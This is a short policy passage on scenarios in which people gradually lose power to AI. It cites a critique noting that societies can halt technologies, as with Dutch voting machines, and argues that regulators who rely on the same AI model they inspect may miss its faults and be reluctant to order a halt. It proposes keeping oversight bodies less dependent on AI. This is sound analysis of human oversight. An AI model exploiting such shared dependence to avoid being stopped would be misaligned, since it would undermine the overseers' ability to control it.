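*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Societies do interrupt technologies, as the Dutch did with voting machines. But AI has kept improving quickly so far, so it is reasonable to plan for uninterrupted improvement, though nobody can be sure it will continue.

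The voting-machine cases are also only partly reassuring because the judges, ministers and board members who ended the use of those machines didn't need them to do their own jobs. But a regulator that used an AI model to inspect other users of the same model might miss the same faults they do, and would lose its own tools if it ordered a halt. One remedy is to keep the bodies that can order a stop less dependent on AI than the institutions they oversee. Their inspectors would then work more slowly than the people they inspect, so governments would have to pay for more inspectors.
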